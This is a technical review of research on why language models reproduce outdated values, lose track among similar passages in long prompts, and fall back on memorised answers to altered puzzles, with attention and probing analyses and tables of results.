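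In one dialogue, the user says that visual learning works best for them and later switches to reading. Just before the question, they mention that visual was an earlier choice and is no longer current. When asked for the latest explicitly updated learning style, Qwen2.5-7B answered "visual", while GPT-4o answered "reading".

In the original dialogues, the user said more ambiguously that they were "still thinking about" the old value. When that remark was near the question, Qwen returned an old value in 85% of 600 dialogues. Some people would also take the remark as a change of mind, so this figure overstates the problem. The rate fell to 25.5% when Guo and colleagues reworded the remark to make clear that the choice was in the past, and to 17% when they replaced it with neutral text.

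The next test changed only the remark's position, using the clearer wording and the same set of messages in both versions. Qwen's old-value rate rose from 14.8% to 36.7% when the remark was moved from 20–32 messages before the question to 2–8 messages before. GPT-4o returned no old values in either version. In a related test with more varied dialogues, Llama-3.1-8B returned old values about equally often wherever the remark was. Sensitivity to a nearby mention therefore seems to be a weakness of only some models.

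Qwen's accuracy on the original dialogues fell from 12% to 7% when the question included a note that later mentions of earlier choices weren't updates. This may be because the phrase "earlier choices" makes the old values more prominent.

### Long logs and the strongest models

The strongest models that Guo and colleagues tested failed on a much harder task. A log describes 16 slots, each holding one parcel or software file with its own identifier. Over 2,048 operations, the contents of two to four slots at a time change places. The model has to ignore operations marked as aborted or as tests, then name the item in one slot. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly and ran out of output space on another nine. Both models answered all 40 correctly when the prompt gave the final contents of the slots.

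All 13 of Opus's wrong answers named an item that had been in the slot earlier. This is weak evidence of old-value errors, because a slot's contents change hundreds of times and there are only 16 items, so almost any wrong item would have been there at some point. In one published example, Opus traced the item backwards correctly through 210 moves, then misread a move involving four slots and followed the wrong item from there. This looks like a slip in a long calculation. Sol failed all four pilot logs but got all four right when the prompt included a correct list of what each slot held just before the last 512 operations.

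Strong models did much better when they could look up each update directly. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 each chose the best option on 88 to 95 of 96 prompts that asked them to book venues or schedule sessions under requirements that changed repeatedly. The remaining responses were unreadable, cut off or missing, so none clearly relied on an outdated requirement. Evidence about what happens inside a model comes from much smaller models.

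### Reading the current value from the model's internal state

Dokme and Heck (2026) point out in *Lost with a Map* that later text can't change what these models have already computed at an earlier position. So an update can't erase the old value where it first appeared. Oh and Demberg (2026) tested how Gemma and Llama models handle updates in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*. In one prompt, box R contains a rabbit and box S contains a sock, and then the boxes swap contents. Oh and Demberg copied internal states between runs and found that the models mostly applied the swap when answering a question about box R, and retrieved "sock" from its original mention. The models didn't seem to make an updated list of the boxes' contents that they could read from.

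An old-value error could still happen because the model has lost track of the current value by the time it answers. Guo and colleagues tested this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read information from a model's internal state. At the answer position, the final layer produces a list of numbers $h$. The probe turns it into a probability for each of the 21 possible values $v$:

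$$q(v \mid h) = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)_v$$

Training adjusts the probe's weights $W$ and $b$ until it predicts the current value well, and leaves the language model unchanged. In dialogues the probe hadn't seen, when the model returned an old value, the probe still gave the current value an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2% in Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on shuffled labels gave it only 3.2% to 6.4%. The real probes' scores were about 7 percentage points lower on these errors than on correct answers, so some information about the current value may have been lost, but most remained.

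A probe is a separate decoder with its own training, so it may find the right answer in a pattern that the model never uses. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that during a model's later training, the accuracy of a fixed probe changed differently from that of a probe retrained at each stage. The CICM probe was also trained on dialogues made with the same templates as the test dialogues, so it could have learned to discount a repeated old value.

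Other studies found less information about the right value. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, put two keys and their values in a prompt and asked Qwen2.5-3B for the first key's value. When the model chose a wrong value, a probe found the right one 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. This fell to 39% when the filler after each key doubled from 256 to 512 tokens. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, tested lists of eight pairs. Across 14 models, their probes found the right value for an average of 32% of the questions the models got wrong, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the listed values. When a later instruction replaced a value, the probe for Pythia-1.4B did little better than guessing.

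The sharpest conflict is with Dokme and Heck, who studied eight models that searched a database for a user. After the user changed a detail, a probe of the model's internal state just before the search request correctly identified which of the two values was current only 51% to 59% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

The results may differ because the probes read the state at different points. A CICM question names the variable before the probe reads the state, whereas Dokme and Heck read the state before the model had named the detail it was about to fill in. When they added that name, the accuracy of a probe for exact values rose from 18–31% to 62–94%. Repeating the old-or-new test at that later point would show whether the difference in timing explains the conflict.

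### Measuring attention to old values

If the current value is still readable, the error may happen when the model selects which value to use. Guo and colleagues added up each head's attention to the old values and to the current one at the answer position, then calculated the share that went to the old ones:

$$\rho_{\text{old}} = \frac{A_{\text{old}}}{A_{\text{old}} + A_{\text{current}}}$$

In Qwen2.5-7B, this share was 19.4 percentage points higher when the model gave an old value than when it answered correctly. In Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was only 1.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 2.8. The probe results were similar in the two models, but the link between attention and errors was clear only in Qwen.

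Even in Qwen, this is only a correlation. The researchers adjusted the comparison for prompt length, but apparently not for whether the old value appeared again near the question. Some of the 19.4 points may come from some dialogues being harder than others.

The researchers also compared dialogues that contained a conflicting update with equally long ones that didn't. In five models, the conflict shifted attention towards the old value, an effect they call attention drift. But the shift also appeared when the models answered correctly, so it can't explain the errors by itself. Some extra attention to the old value is unsurprising, since an old meal preference matches a question about meals better than unrelated text does.

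### Replacing parts of a failed run

To test for causes, Guo and colleagues took 120 list prompts on which Qwen2.5-7B had failed and made a second version of each by renaming the variable in the earlier entries. The same values stayed in the same places, but only the current one belonged to the variable in the question. Qwen answered these versions correctly. The researchers then reran each failed prompt, replacing one component with its counterpart from the successful run.

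They measured the effect using the gap $g$ between the model's scores for the current and old values:

$$R = 100 \times \frac{g_{\text{replaced}} - g_{\text{failed}}}{g_{\text{successful}} - g_{\text{failed}}}$$

If the gap is −2 in the failed run, 3 in the successful run and 1 after the replacement, the recovery $R$ is 60%. A negative $R$ means the replacement pushed the model further towards the old value.

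| Component replaced in Qwen2.5-7B | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| Internal states in early and middle layers | −0.5% |
| Internal states in late layers | 78.1% |
| Keys of the old entries | 49.2% |
| Key of the current entry | −21.3% |
| Keys of all the entries | 11.1% |
| Query at the final position | 11.2% |

The 78.1% figure is less informative than it looks. In the late layers, the successful run's answer may already be mostly fixed, so copying the run's internal state can copy the answer too.

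The result for the old entries' keys is better evidence. Replacing only those keys with keys from a different variable's entries closed about half the gap, which is causal evidence that matches with old entries contribute to the errors in Qwen2.5-7B. Replacing the current entry's key made the result worse, so that key doesn't seem to have been the problem.

### Removing heads from a small model

Guo and colleagues used Pythia-160M to identify individual heads, because it has only 144 of them. They selected the heads that most promoted old values, then removed them and tested the model on 73 other old-value errors. This corrected 38.4% of the errors. Removing random sets of heads from the same layers corrected 8.7% on average, though some sets corrected nearly 30%. So the selected heads help cause the errors in Pythia-160M, but the experiment provides little evidence about larger models.

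One attention head gave the current value an average of 57% of its attention when the model answered correctly, but only 8% when the model returned an old value. The information it would copy from the current value's position hardly changed, so the head failed because it attended to the wrong place. Replacing some of the inputs to this head's keys recovered 75% of the gap between the answers' scores, compared with 6% for random inputs.

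Whether a repair works also depends on when the question comes. In another test of Pythia-160M, replacing the current entry's key with one from a successful run corrected 93% of the errors when the question came straight after the update. It corrected only 9% of the same errors when the rest of the conversation, including another mention of the old value, came before the question.

Dokme and Heck found that right after an update, their eight models' preference between the two values depended more on the new mention than on the old one. Four turns later, the preference depended about equally on both mentions in four models and more on the old one in the other four.

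The researchers also provide causal evidence for a Llama model, where the attention measure had shown no clear difference. When a model used an outdated value in a search, they reran that step while preventing later positions from attending to the old mention. This fixed 17 of 28 errors (61%) in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and 47 of 121 (39%) in a Llama model with 8 billion. Blocking random or unrelated text fixed only 7% to 11%. The errors that disappeared are clear reproduction errors, but most of the Llama errors remained, so the old mention isn't the whole explanation.

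### Why several old values can outweigh the current one

Guo and colleagues explain the errors with a one-layer model in which the probability of copying a value equals its attention share. Suppose the current value has a score of $s$, each of $k$ old values has a score of $s-d$, and no other text matters. The current value's share is then

$$\frac{e^s}{e^s + k e^{s-d}} = \frac{1}{1 + k e^{-d}}$$

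If the current value's score leads each old value's score by $d = 1$, the current value gets 73% of the attention against one old value, 48% against three, and 21% against ten. Its share falls even though its score stays the same. To keep at least half of the attention against $k$ old values, it needs a lead $d$ of at least the natural logarithm of $k$, which is about 4.2 for 64 old values and 5.5 for 256.

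This is a special case of a more general result in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024), which proves that if scores stay within fixed limits, every item's attention share shrinks towards zero as the number of items grows. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) tests a possible remedy in document search, multiplying the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of items. This increases the best match's lead as the context grows, but it would make the error worse if an old value already had the highest score.

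Another possible remedy is to stop similar entries from gaining attention just because there are many of them. *Beyond Multiplicity Correction* (2026) shows that, in a simplified attention step, averaging the scores within each group of competing entries lets the right item dominate with a smaller lead than correcting for group size does. The system would still have to work out which entries belong together.

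The formula explains less about the experiments than it first appears to. With three old values and $d=1$, the current value has 48% of the attention and each old value has 17%. If the model chose values at random in proportion to these shares, it would return an old value about half the time. But in most of the experiments, including those on Qwen and Llama, the models always chose the most likely next token. The simple model would then return the current value every time, because that value has the largest share.

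Under that rule, the model makes an error only when a single old value scores higher than the current one. If scores vary from entry to entry, this becomes more likely as old values accumulate, because any of them could score highly. The Pythia head fits this explanation. When the model made an error, the strongest old value scored 6.3 points above the current value on average. Chattaraj and Raj also found that accuracy on long lists alternated between over 85% and under 5% from one run to another, which looks more like one value clearly outscoring the others than a gradual loss of attention.

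Repeating an old value has a stronger effect because both mentions promote the same answer. In the simple model, two mentions of an old value outweigh one mention of the current value if each old mention scores less than 0.69 below the current one. This could partly explain why a repeated value comes back. It can't explain the effect of moving the remark closer to the question, because the number of mentions stayed the same.

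A more recent value doesn't always get a higher score. Many models represent position by rotating queries and keys, which is called rotary position encoding. A head's score for otherwise identical entries can then rise and fall with distance like a wave. Guo and colleagues give an example with a wave that repeats every 10 positions. If the current value is 1 position from the question and the old value is 5 positions away, the odds are about 6 to 1 in favour of the current value. If both move 5 positions further away, the odds are about 6 to 1 in favour of the old one. Real heads combine many such waves and can learn to prefer recent entries over the distances that matter, so the example shows only that rotary encoding doesn't guarantee this preference.

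### Redirecting attention

If poor selection causes the error, shifting attention to the current value should correct it. To shift it, Guo and colleagues added a number $\beta$ to the scores of the current value's positions and subtracted it from those of the old values, in selected heads at the end of the prompt. This multiplies the ratio of current to old attention by $e^{2\beta}$. In the example with three old values, setting $\beta$ to 1 would raise the current value's share from 48% to 87%.

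A fixed version of the method uses the same $\beta$ for every prompt. An adaptive version measures the ratio of attention on the current value to attention on the old ones, and adds enough to reach a target ratio, up to a limit. The target was about 55 for four of the five models that used the adaptive version. The researchers chose the heads and settings using 240 of the dialogues and tested them on the other 960. They also tested a simpler remedy, a reminder of the current value just before the question.

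| Model | Version | Original accuracy | With redirection | With a reminder | Old-value errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Adaptive | 16% | 95% | 99% | 678 of 711 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Adaptive | 28% | 93% | 69% | 514 of 541 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adaptive | 42% | 89% | 65% | 395 of 467 |
| Mistral-7B | Adaptive | 5% | 81% | 98% | 564 of 674 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Adaptive | 47% | 92% | 83% | 407 of 455 |
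| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed | 38% | 69% | 88% | 208 of 487 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Fixed | 41% | 42% | 99% | 13 of 491 |

At least 98% of already correct answers stayed correct. With the adaptive version, changing attention at random positions had almost no effect on average, changing it in random heads slightly lowered accuracy, and reversing the direction of the change lowered accuracy by 4 to 28 points. These results are good causal evidence that attention to these values can control the answer in the five models. They don't prove that poor attention caused every original error, because a large enough change in attention could also override some other fault.

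The method's main limitation is that it requires the answer in advance. Before the method changes anything, a program finds the current value using a list of the variables, their possible values and the usual phrasing of updates. That program could answer the question itself, so redirection is more useful as an experiment than as a product feature. Redirection also requires access to the model's internals.

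The test was fairly easy to prepare for because it used the same variables, values and templates as the dialogues used to choose the settings. Half of the dialogues also contained the "still thinking about" remark, which the program had a special rule to ignore. The remark is ambiguous, so some of the answers that were corrected may have been reasonable readings of what the user said. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the method improved results no more than some random sets of heads did.

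A reminder is much easier to add and works better in the Qwen and Mistral models, though it also requires knowing the current value. Karim and colleagues similarly found that repeating the correct pair every 128 tokens raised Qwen2.5-3B's correct answers from 0 to 399 out of 400 when 1,024 tokens of filler followed each key. Oddly, Llama-3.1-8B still got about a third of the CICM questions wrong after a reminder had given it the answer, perhaps because the reminder was just one more mention competing with the rest.

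Ravulapalli and colleagues tried a repair that doesn't require knowing the correct answer. When a probe's reading differed from the model's output, they pushed the model's internal state towards the probe's reading. Accuracy rose in all eight models tested, by an average of 17 points, but 3% to 36% of previously correct answers became wrong. The method is unlikely to help much with updates, because it relies on the kind of probe that did little better than guessing when an instruction replaced a value.

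Dokme and Heck offer a more practical approach for systems that fill in forms or search databases. A small probe checks which details belong in the search, and ordinary software takes the latest value of each one from the user's messages. Across five models, the share of exactly correct searches rose from 32% to 62%. In a separate analysis of details missing from searches, the system restored 83% of those where the model had favoured the right value but left it out, but only 13% of those where the model had favoured a wrong value.

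## Similar statements in long inputs

Text other than outdated values can also distract a language model from the right answer. A long contract or email archive contains many passages that resemble the one a question needs, and longer documents usually contain more of them. Language models often perform worse as their input grows, but researchers disagree about whether the cause is the length itself or the similar passages that come with it. Shorter prompts would help if the cause is length, but removing a few confusing passages would help more if it is similarity.

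### Chroma's report on context rot

In 2025 Chroma, a company that sells retrieval software, called this decline "context rot". In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and models from the Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3 families. They hid a sentence in a long collection of essays or scientific papers and asked about it. One such sentence said that the best writing tip the speaker had received from a college classmate was to write every week.

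They then added one or four distractors, such as the best tip from a college professor or from a high school classmate. These are look-alike statements, which share the form or topic of the evidence but don't answer the question. A rival statement would give a different answer to the same question, for example that the college classmate's best tip was to write every month.

One distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. The drop was larger in longer inputs. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 tended to reply that they couldn't find the answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer.

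Accuracy also fell without distractors, and Hong and colleagues attribute this drop to input length. But adding essays to lengthen an input also changes its content, which affected accuracy. The models found a hidden sentence about search technology more easily than one about writing when the surrounding text was essays, but the sentence's topic hardly mattered when the surrounding text was scientific papers. Chroma also has a commercial interest in showing that long prompts are unreliable, although it published its code so others could repeat the tests.

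### The case that length alone does harm

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) make the most careful case that input length itself hurts performance, in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They inserted up to 30,000 tokens between the information and the question in short problems. The tasks were school maths, multiple-choice questions, programming, and adding three variables from a list of 50. Most experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

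In a separate run, the models had to recite each problem word for word. With 30,000 tokens of essays added to the input, Llama recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy at answering them fell by 24.2%.

Du and colleagues then removed possible distractions step by step. When they replaced the essays with spaces, Llama's score at adding variables still fell by up to 48 percentage points. When they put the spaces first, so that the information came right before the question, Llama's score fell by up to 20 points and Mistral's by up to 17.

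Finally, Du and colleagues masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the original problem, though the position numbers still counted the masked tokens. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's score fell from 62.8% to 41.7% on multiple-choice questions and from 97% to 47% on adding variables. Because the filler could not compete for attention, they conclude that length alone lowers performance.

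One weakness is that a model may recite a problem correctly in one run but overlook part of it when solving it in another. The results for larger models are also mixed. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on maths and 1 on multiple-choice questions, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 on maths. Claude's multiple-choice score fell by 67.6 points to 14.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so it was probably failing to answer in the required form. Claude's figures for programming and adding variables are identical at every length, which looks like a mistake in the table.

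### How much attention similar text can take

The softmax formula gives a reason to suspect similar text more than length. Suppose the token with the answer has an attention score of 5, and a thousand unrelated tokens have a score of −3 each:

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + 1000\,e^{-3}} \approx \frac{148}{148+50} \approx 75\%$$

The answer keeps about three quarters of the attention. Now add four rivals with a score of 4.5:

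$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + 1000\,e^{-3} + 4e^{4.5}} \approx \frac{148}{148+50+360} \approx 27\%$$

Each rival takes as much attention as about 1,800 unrelated tokens. Enough unrelated text can still draw most of the attention away from the answer. With 32,000 unrelated tokens and no rivals, the answer would get only 8.5% of the attention if those tokens scored −3, but 93% if they scored −8. The formula therefore can't settle the dispute without evidence of how real models score unrelated text.

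### The secret-code experiment

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) provides some of that evidence. Each prompt contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" at a random position, and ended by asking for the river's code. Liu filled the rest with either neutral text (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or competing statements. The competing statements had the same wording as the river statement, but each used a noun drawn at random from a list of 51. Most were therefore look-alikes that gave the code of something else, but some were rivals that gave another code for the river.

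At 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 96% to 100% when the filler was neutral and 11% to 21% when it consisted of competing statements. Length was the same in both conditions, so it can't explain the difference. Neutral text of up to 4,000 tokens also barely lowered the scores of three of the other four models, but the fourth, OLMo-2-1B, fell to 91% at 2,048 tokens.

Rivals seem to have caused nearly all of the decline in performance. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models scored 97% to 100% when there were only look-alikes, and 25% to 52% when there was at least one rival. Liu also measured the log-probability of the correct code. For Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens, it was lower than in a prompt with no filler by 0.03 nats without rivals, 1.37 with one and 3.45 with six or more. This means the correct code was about a quarter as likely with one rival as with no filler,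 and about 3% as likely with six or more.

The comparison has a serious problem, though, because nothing in the prompt indicates which of the river's codes is correct. A perfect reader who saw two codes would have to guess and be right half the time. The 32,000-token prompts contained about 50 rivals on average, so a guess would be right about 2% of the time. Much of the harm from rivals therefore comes from the question having no clear answer. Lists of updates avoid this problem because the latest value is correct by rule. Liu's test would be more informative with a similar rule, such as marking one code as verified.

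The results for look-alikes don't have this flaw, but they stop at 2,048 tokens because every prompt of 4,096 tokens or more contained a rival. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) tested look-alikes in prompts of about 20,000 tokens. Each prompt had 300 records, only one of which answered the question.

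| Other records in the prompt | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | 100% | 100% |
| Same subject area, different kind of fact | 100% | 100% |
| Same format, different name | 88.9% | 96.7% |
| Names that share a surname with the right one | 100% | 98.3% |

Look-alikes in the same format did some harm, but far less than Liu's rivals. Only Claude's drop in that condition was statistically significant. Surprisingly, similar names did less harm than a shared format. Ghaffari and colleagues suggest the first names were still enough to tell the records apart, but they didn't test this.

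### Attention share as a predictor

Liu also measured how much attention the correct statement received. For each model and set-up, Liu chose the eight heads that attended to it most when there was no filler, then averaged the share of their attention that it received. The averages ranged from 51% to 77% without filler and from 17% to 31% with competing statements.

Across 126,473 trials, the logarithm of the attention share explained 35% to 58% of the variation in loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of the prompt's length explained only 2% to 8%. Those prompts ranged from just 512 to 2,048 tokens, which limited how much length could affect the loss, but the attention share also predicted loss much better than length did in two models tested at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the share fell to about 35%, then rose steeply. The drop from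 75% to 27% in the worked example would cross that threshold.

When there were no rivals, attention share explained only 2% to 10% of the variation. Liu didn't test whether changing the attention shares changed the answers, so the evidence is only a correlation. Guo and colleagues redirected attention in other models, and this corrected many old-value errors. Liu's attention results also come from a single synthetic task and models with at most 3 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the strongest models.

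### Why hidden text is a poor control

Liu repeated Du and colleagues' masking on the secret-code task. With 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 96% to 99% when it could attend to the filler and 48% to 54% when Liu masked it. If masking isolated the effect of length, unmasked filler of the same length should have lowered the score at least as much.

Liu's explanation is that masking leaves a long gap in the position numbers, which models never encounter in training. That is plausible, and it means the losses from masking don't measure how much an ordinary long prompt hurts performance. Spaces aren't a neutral filler either. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% on multiple-choice questions without filler. With 4,096 tokens of filler, it scored 57.5% with neutral text, 53.9% with masked text and 36.0% with spaces.

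These results weaken the evidence from masking and spaces, but not the evidence from essays. Essays are ordinary visible text, and they made Llama and Mistral much worse at Du and colleagues' tasks. The two studies' results may differ because finding a code takes one lookup, while a maths problem also requires the model to use what it finds. Liu accepts that length might harm reasoning, and didn't test visible neutral text on reasoning tasks beyond about 4,000 tokens.

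Another experiment suggests that unrelated text makes at least some models perform worse. In *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, Arjmandi (2026) asked models about simple facts, such as where someone had left a football, that were scattered through prose from novels. Arjmandi then shortened the prose until each prompt was about a quarter of its original length, but kept every fact. Scores rose from 20% to 28% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 33% to 43% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but hardly changed for Claude Opus 4.7 (about 73%) and GPT-5.5 (about 94%). Any facts that could be confused with the answer were still there, so the improvements probably came from removing unrelated prose.

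Cutting text from a prompt without checking its content is risky. When Arjmandi did this to the middle of the same prompts, GPT-5.5's score fell from 92% to 31%, because the cuts usually removed facts it needed.

### Why the first few distractors do the most harm

*The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) kept prompts at a fixed length and varied the proportion of "hard" distractors. These were Wikipedia passages on the topic of the question that didn't contain the answer, like those a document search can return. The rest of the filler was random passages or repeated sentences about grass and sky.

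In one set of prompts with 128,000 tokens, the first 10% of distractors caused 58% of Qwen2.5-7B's total drop in accuracy. They would have caused 10% if every distractor did equal harm. The first distractors did more than their share of the harm across most of the models and datasets, though the size of the effect varied.

Attention can explain this. In an illustration by Gao and colleagues, the correct passage scores 9, each hard distractor 8 and each easy one 1. With 100 easy distractors, the correct passage gets 97% of the attention. Replacing ten of them with hard ones cuts its share to 21%, a larger drop than replacing the other ninety, which lowers it to 3%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the measured gap between hard and easy distractors averaged 5.8 points, so a token in a hard distractor got about 340 times as much attention as one in an easy distractor.

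Ghaffari and colleagues give a different explanation, in which the highest-scoring distractor does the damage. They assume that each distractor's score varies randomly around zero, following a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If any score exceeds a threshold $b$, the answer gets too little attention and accuracy is at most a base rate $a_0$. With $N$ distractors, accuracy can then be no higher than

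$$a_0 + (1-a_0)\,\Phi(b/\sigma)^N$$

where $\Phi(b/\sigma)$ is the chance that one distractor stays below the threshold. If the threshold is 3 standard deviations above average, each distractor has only a 0.13% chance of exceeding it. The chance that all of them stay below is 87% for 100 distractors but only 26% for 1,000.

This account also implies that the first few distractors do the most harm. The expected highest score rises by about 1.5 standard deviations between one distractor and ten, but by only 1.0 between ten and a hundred. For a model to stay accurate, the answer's lead must grow roughly as $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$, which rises slowly, from about 3.0 standard deviations for 100 distractors to 5.3 for a million.

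The theory assumes that distractors' scores are independent, which is unlikely when they share the same wording. In Ghaffari and colleagues' test of the theory, GPT-4o found a fact among several decoys in 10 out of 10 trials with 100 surrounding sentences, and in 8 out of 10 at each of 300, 500 and 1,000. Both wrong answers at each of the longer lengths were values from decoys. But ten trials per length are too few to establish a decline, and the theory doesn't predict that accuracy would level off at 80%.

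### Removing distractors or shortening the prompt

If the first few distractors do most of the harm, removing only some of them should help very little. Gao and colleagues tested this with two kinds of prompt, each about 131,000 tokens long. In one, 80% of the distractors were hard, and they gradually removed the hard ones. In the other, 80% were random passages, and they gradually removed those.

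Shortening the prompts to 47,000 tokens raised accuracy by nearly the same amount whether hard distractors or random passages were removed. Removing hard distractors worked better only below that length, as their proportion approached zero. Removing random passages helped even though all the hard distractors remained, which is evidence that length also matters. The result could also mean that random Wikipedia passages compete for attention more than sentences about grass do.

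Another test by Gao and colleagues is less convincing because it reduced the number of hard distractors along with the length of the prompt. They shortened prompts while keeping the proportion of hard distractors constant, and attribute the improvement to length. But when hard distractors make up half of the filler, cutting a prompt from 131,000 to 27,000 tokens also removes about four fifths of them.

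Du and colleagues remove both possible causes by having the model recite the relevant text, then answer in a new prompt that contains only that text and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of essays in the input, this raised Mistral's maths score from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o improved by up to 4 points on questions about documents. A similar passage could still mislead the model into reciting the wrong text in the first step.

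Gao and colleagues tried to make Llama's attention more selective by dividing its attention scores by 0.9, which widens the gaps between them and should favour the correct passage. Accuracy fell at every proportion of hard distractors, probably because the model was trained with the original scale.

### Copying distractors into the reasoning

Models that reason step by step before answering can also copy irrelevant text into their reasoning. In *Copy Less, Ground More*, Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave seven such models arithmetic problems scattered through long numerical descriptions. They measured the share of three-token sequences in the reasoning that also appeared in the prompt. As prompts grew from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, this share rose from 20% to 30% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 42% to 71% for Qwen-3.5-Plus.

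Part of that rise may be coincidence, because a longer prompt contains more short sequences to match. Ten-token matches are better evidence of copying. With the longest prompts, 53% of the ten-token sequences in Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning also appeared in the prompt.

DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 55% to 64% of the longest problems correctly when the ten-token overlap was below 40%. At higher overlaps, its accuracy fell to 11% and then to zero. Its correct solutions copied more of the relevant text and less of the rest. This doesn't prove that copying caused the failures, since a model may copy more when it is already failing to solve a problem. But copying can use up the space for an answer. In another task, a Qwen model had to find the most frequent words in a long list of nonsense words, but it filled all 16,384 tokens of its output with copied text and never answered.

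Copying a distractor into the reasoning isn't necessarily a reproduction error, because the final answer may still be right. Fang and colleagues nevertheless tried to reduce it with a training method called GEAR, which rewards copying from the relevant text and penalises copying from the rest:

$$R = R_{\text{correct}} + 0.1\,O_{\text{relevant}} - 0.3\,O_{\text{distractor}}$$

Here $R_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and each $O$ is the share of three-token sequences in the reasoning that match that part of the prompt. These are Qwen3.5-9B's average scores on tests with up to 32,000 tokens:

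| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 68.7 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 78.5 |
| With the reward for relevant text | 73.4 |
| With the penalty for distractors | 72.0 |
| With both (GEAR) | 81.3 |

A reward for relevant text, used alone, made another Qwen model copy more of everything, while a penalty alone may discourage useful copying too. Using both helped all three models tested. In tests with up to 128,000 tokens, GEAR added 2.1 to 4.6 points after the gains from training on correct answers. That training had already added 11 points for Qwen3.5-9B, so GEAR's further gain was modest by comparison.

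The result also depends on the weights. With both set to 0.1, the average on the shorter tests was 78.4, no better than rewarding correct answers alone. Fang and colleagues compared weights on the same tests they used to report the main results, which may make GEAR look slightly better than it is.

GEAR also needs labels showing which text is relevant during training. For ordinary documents, software picks one to three short passages, generates a question from them and treats everything else as a distractor. It checks that the chosen passages are enough to answer the question, but the rest of the document may also contain useful information, and GEAR would penalise the model for copying it.

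### How the strongest models score

The multi-round test MRCR measures how well newer models handle similar passages. The prompt is a long chat in which the user makes the same request several times, for example for a poem about the sea. The model must then reproduce one of the replies, such as the third poem. In the eight-request version, the other seven replies closely resemble the right one. Software scores how similar the model's text is to the right reply, so the wrong poem can still earn some credit.

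*Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison from March, lists scores on this version at a million tokens of 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 24.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% on chats of 512,000 to a million tokens. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed scores of 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra on chats in that range. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on chats half as long. The software developer Simon Willison said that OpenAI "may have vanquished" one of the problems with long contexts.

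These scores are good evidence that a model can pick out the right passage among close look-alikes, even in a very long input. They are compatible with Ghaffari and colleagues' theory, because the lead the theory requires grows slowly. But MRCR only requires the model to find a passage and copy it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% on the shorter of these chats but failed most of the questions about Guo and colleagues' operational logs, where it also had to do a long calculation.

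## Famous puzzles with a changed detail

In an old riddle, a condemned man must choose between three rooms. The first is on fire, the second contains armed killers, and the third contains lions that haven't eaten in three years. He should choose the third room, because the lions will have starved to death.

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, gave GPT, Gemini and Claude models a version of the riddle in which the lions had gone only three days without food. All three models still chose the lions because they would be dead or too weak to attack, but a lion can easily survive three days without eating. The intended answer was the fire, which the new version placed in a fireplace. That answer is debatable, but the models' reasoning clearly comes from the original riddle.

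The prompt didn't contain the original riddle, so an induction head had nothing to copy. The familiar answer must have come from the models' weights. Researchers can't easily delete a riddle from the weights, so they change the riddle in the prompt instead.

### How much a small change matters

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues wrote 149 altered versions of 25 well-known puzzles, with different answers from the originals. The best of the 11 models they tested solved nearly all the originals. On the altered versions, OpenAI's o3 scored 60%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58%, Claude Sonnet 4 54% and GPT-4o 30%. Five small open models scored between 22% and 50%.

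The researchers split 50 solutions from the open models into steps and had GPT-4o classify each step to find out where the reasoning went wrong. About half of the steps were sound. When a step started from a bad premise, the most common fault was too little evidence for the conclusion (24–27% of these errors, depending on the model), followed by assumptions the puzzle didn't support (21–23%), distorted facts (18–22%), mistakes carried over from an earlier step (17–20%) and assumptions wrongly derived from earlier steps (13–15%). Many of the faulty conclusions came from failing to rule out wrong options.

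These categories describe bad reasoning in general and don't record whether a step came from the original puzzle, so they can't show how many failures were due to recall. GPT-4o's labels also matched human labels only 71% of the time.

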